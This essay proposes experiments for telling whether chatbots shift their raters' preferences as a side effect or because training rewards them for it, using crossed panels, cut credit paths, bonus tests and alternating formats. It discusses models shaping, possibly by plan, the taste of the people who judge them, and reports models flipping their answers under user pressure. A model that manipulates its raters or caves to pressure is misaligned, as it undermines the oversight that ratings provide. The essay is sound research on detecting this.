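Changes in behaviour are easier to document than changes in taste. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) examined more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after the release of ChatGPT. Trends in vocabulary and style broadly matched the changes a language model made when revising 3,000 passages by human writers. This suggests that many authors were using such models, but an author can paste in a revised paragraph without coming to like its style any more. In a small pilot study, readers found the revised passages easier to understand and more exciting, but this again measures liking at only one time.

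*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) concludes that generated text is already affecting the criteria that people apply to scientific papers about AI. But if models write part of the assessments, the criteria can change without any reviewer changing their mind. Unscripted speech would be better evidence of changed habits, because people can't paste a model's words into a conversation. Even then, people who use a word more often may not prefer answers that contain it.

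### Ratings that move while taste stays the same

Raters are also inconsistent over much shorter periods. In *PRISM-X*, participants scored four conversations and also ranked them. The highest-scoring conversation ranked first only 68.8% of the time. If such inconsistency is random, it mostly averages out over many raters, but it makes small changes in taste hard to detect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress has a shared effect on raters, which would not average out. In their model, the share of raters who prefer an answer is an average over the states in which raters work. Suppose calm raters choose a sympathetic answer over a brisk one 50% of the time, and stressed raters 70% of the time. If the share of stressed raters rises from 20% to 50%, support for the sympathetic answer rises from 54% to 60%. This would look like drift between generations, but it would disappear once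 the raters had rested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets usually don't record what raters had seen before or how long they had been working, so researchers often can't check for this effect afterwards.

Rating might also create preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and researchers secretly swapped their choices. The false choices influenced what the same people chose later. An annotation tool that displayed the wrong answer as a rater's choice might have a similar effect.

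The usual checks on a reward model could easily miss a modest change in taste. When Wu reversed 10% of the preference labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model required 33%. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing those of clear ones. A gradual change in taste would probably reverse close comparisons first, so a developer should check those separately.

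### A crossed panel of raters and answers

No published study seems to have measured how far rater taste has moved between model generations. To do so, researchers could have two groups judge the same answers, one that has used the earlier chatbot and one that has not. The answers should come from both the earlier chatbot and its successor. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 100:

| Raters | Earlier chatbot's answers | Successor's answers |
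|---|---|---|
| Have not used the earlier chatbot | 50 | 55 |
| Have used it for a year | 54 | 74 |

A company that compared only the scores at each release would see a rise from 50 to 74. The crossed panel divides these 24 points into parts. People who have not used the earlier chatbot prefer the successor by 5 points, which is an improvement by the original standard. A year of use has raised the score for the earlier chatbot's answers by 4 points, perhaps because people have become more generous. If nothing else had changed, experienced users would give the successor 50 + 5 + 4 = 59. They give it 15 points more:

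(74 − 54) − (55 − 50) = 15

These 15 points reflect a change in which answers people favour. The other 4 could come from raters becoming more generous or from a taste for something both chatbots have in common. Pairs of answers with the same content but different layouts would help distinguish the two, because raters who had only become more generous would still choose between the answers as before.

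Researchers should decide at random who uses the chatbot, so that the two groups are alike in other ways. People who have avoided chatbots by choice are a poor comparison group and are becoming rare. In *PRISM-X*, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1% in two years. It may be more practical to give people chatbots with different styles, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, and compare their taste at the end. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* describes a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation, so developers can evidently take part in such research.

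The panel also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of three percentage points between two groups' choices, researchers would need about 4,400 comparisons from each group, and more if each person made several. A cheaper first step would be to ask the returning PRISM participants to rate the same answers they rated in 2023. This would show whether their taste had changed in two years, but not whether chatbots caused the change.

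### Why a change that suits the next model is weak evidence

The company trained its next model on ratings from people who had used the earlier one, so the next model would suit them whichever way their taste had moved. If they had come to prefer prose, the company would have trained a successor that wrote more prose, and the change in taste would have favoured that successor instead. The 15 points therefore need not be suspicious just because they favour the company's own next model.

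The company could remove this effect by training another successor on ratings from before the earlier chatbot's release. If the change in taste also favoured that model, adaptation could not be the reason. The reason could be that the model resembles the earlier chatbot, since models from the same company often share training data and habits of style, and people may like what is familiar. The result would still not show that any update or selection step had rewarded the earlier chatbot for making its style familiar.

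### Training with the credit path intact or cut

A crossed panel can measure how much taste drifts, but not how much of that drift is a side effect and how much results from optimization pressure. To separate the two, researchers would have to train matched sets of chatbots that differ only in whether a model is rewarded for the taste it creates.

All the chatbots would start from the same parameters and go through the same number of updates and selection rounds, each with its own randomly assigned group of users. In one set, each chatbot's score would come from its own users after several months, which would keep the credit path intact. In the other set, each chatbot's score would come from people who had spent those months with a different copy. Researchers could arrange this by context swapping, as Krueger and colleagues did in simulations.

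Suppose the crossed panel then finds 15 points of drift among users of the chatbots with an intact path and 9 among users of the others. The estimate is

15 − 9 = 6

so 6 of the 15 points come from optimization pressure and 9 are a side effect. The 9 points would include any influence that a model had planned but no training step had rewarded.

The cut must not change anything else. Using only raters who had never seen a chatbot would also cut the path, but it would stop the models from adapting to tastes they had created, which could reduce drift for a reason unrelated to credit. Researchers should also make sure that both groups read about the same number of answers, because people may use a more appealing chatbot more often and so change more. With this control, researchers would miss any pressure that works by increasing use, so it would be useful to report results with and without the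 control.

A single pair of training runs would be weak evidence. If the standard deviation of drift across otherwise identical runs were 4 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 5.7, almost as large as the effect. With eight runs of each kind, the standard error would fall to 2. There could also be no measurable difference because the experiment used too few rounds of selection or too weak a model, so a null result would not rule out pressure in a larger system.

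Simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones here, though they would be much cheaper. *PRISM-X* used GPT-4o to imitate each participant. Given the real conversations, GPT-4o ranked the four models overall much as people did, but it identified an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. More importantly, a simulated user's taste can change only in ways that its design and underlying model allow. Simulations can therefore help test whether a training method would exploit a given kind of change, but they can't show how much real people's taste would change.

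### Making a different taste easier to please

Another test is to change which taste earns the higher score. Researchers could regularly check whether each user prefers lists or prose. In one version of the experiment, they would add five points to every rating from a user who prefers lists, whatever the answer looked like. In the other, they would add the five points to ratings from users who prefer prose.

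The bonus is the same for every answer a given user sees, so it doesn't affect which answer suits that user best. Unrewarded drift doesn't depend on which taste is easier to please, so it should be the same in both versions. If the process rewards models for changing people, taste should move towards whichever group brings the bonus. If taste moved 15 points towards lists with a bonus for lists, but only 3 points with a bonus for prose, the reward would clearly have affected the drift.

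This test works well for showing whether a training process can reward a change in taste. It is less useful for measuring how much of the ordinary drift is rewarded, because people with one taste may be easier to please than people with another, even without a bonus. The crossed panel can help here by showing whether users rate more generously or more critically as their taste changes.

Researchers would also have to check how the developer combines ratings. If most list-lovers already receive lists, a reward model that doesn't account for users' histories may wrongly score lists higher because of their bonus. Researchers could detect this by giving every user both styles equally often and checking whether the response to the bonus disappears.

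### Alternating what people see

Computer scientists have developed a test of whether a model is causing changes in the stream of data it receives. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call such changes performative drift, and those with other causes intrinsic drift. Ordinary drift detectors respond to both. Their method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, works in three steps:

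1. It divides incoming cases into bands according to some feature and gives neighbouring bands different predictions, regardless of what the usual model would predict.
2. After a fixed period it swaps the predictions, and it keeps swapping them at regular intervals.
3. It tests whether the cases in a band became more or less common depending on which prediction they received.

A change from outside is unlikely to reverse every time the predictions do. In tests on artificial data, detection was more reliable with longer periods between swaps, and the method often missed weak effects when the periods were short. Detection was less reliable when the usual model handled more of the cases. When there was no performative drift, the method still reported some in 0–20% of runs, depending on the settings, which is fairly often for a test with a significance threshold of 1%.

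A chatbot could answer cooking questions with lists and travel questions with prose for a month, then swap the formats. If people increasingly chose lists for whichever topic was getting them at the time, the chatbot would be the likely cause. The original method counts how often different cases arrive, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare people's choices between fixed answers. Otherwise, it might only detect that people who like lists were asking more questions.

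Influence on human taste may be hard to detect with this method. If people take a year to get used to lists, monthly swaps will reverse the influence before it has an effect. A liking for lists in recipes may also spread to travel advice. Gower-Winter and colleagues found a similar problem in their artificial data, where narrow bands made detection harder if influence on one case also produced quite different cases. Assigning whole users to alternating styles would avoid the problem of spread between topics, but would not help if taste changes slowly. A positive result would show only that the chatbot had changed its data, which can happen with or without a reward for doing so.

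### Raters who leave and tastes that spread

People who drop out can distort any of these comparisons. If 50 of 100 raters like lists, and 20 of the other 50 stop using a chatbot because it writes lists, support for lists among the remaining 80 rises to 62.5%, although nobody's taste has changed. Researchers should therefore test everyone they assigned, including those who dropped out. They should also analyse the remaining users separately, since a developer who uses only their ratings may reward a chatbot for driving the others away.

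A general fashion for short paragraphs would affect both groups in a crossed panel and cancel out if they rate at the same time. It would not cancel out if heavy chatbot users also followed fashions more closely, which is another reason to assign people at random. If the PRISM participants rated their old answers again without a comparison group, fashion could account for the whole change.

An experiment can easily control for changes in instructions by giving every rater the same ones. But a company may rewrite its guidelines because its staff have come to like the chatbot's style. The chatbot would then influence ratings through the guidelines, and an experiment with fixed instructions would miss that influence. Researchers could at least measure how much the new guidelines change ratings by having separate groups apply the old and new versions to the same answers.

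Annotators who use language models are harder to deal with. If members of both groups paste the answers into the same chatbot and submit its choice, their ratings will look alike however much their own taste differs. The ratings may also shift suddenly when the company updates the chatbot. Asking a model for a second opinion may not help much. In tests by Wu, models typically switched their choice between two answers about 91% of the time when a user pressed them to. Supervised rating sessions would reduce the problem, at some cost.

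Finally, people can pick up a taste for a chatbot's style without using it, from colleagues' emails or websites written with its help. If the comparison group in the crossed panel had acquired a third of the 15-point change this way, the measured effect would be only 10 points. Spread between groups would also make optimization pressure look smaller. If each group's final change in taste were three quarters its own and one quarter the other group's, the 15 and 9 points of drift would become 13.5 and 10.5, and the estimated pressure would fall from 6 points to 3. Assigning whole workplaces or towns to the same chatbot would reduce this mixing, but some influence from a product used by hundreds of millions of people will probably reach every comparison group.
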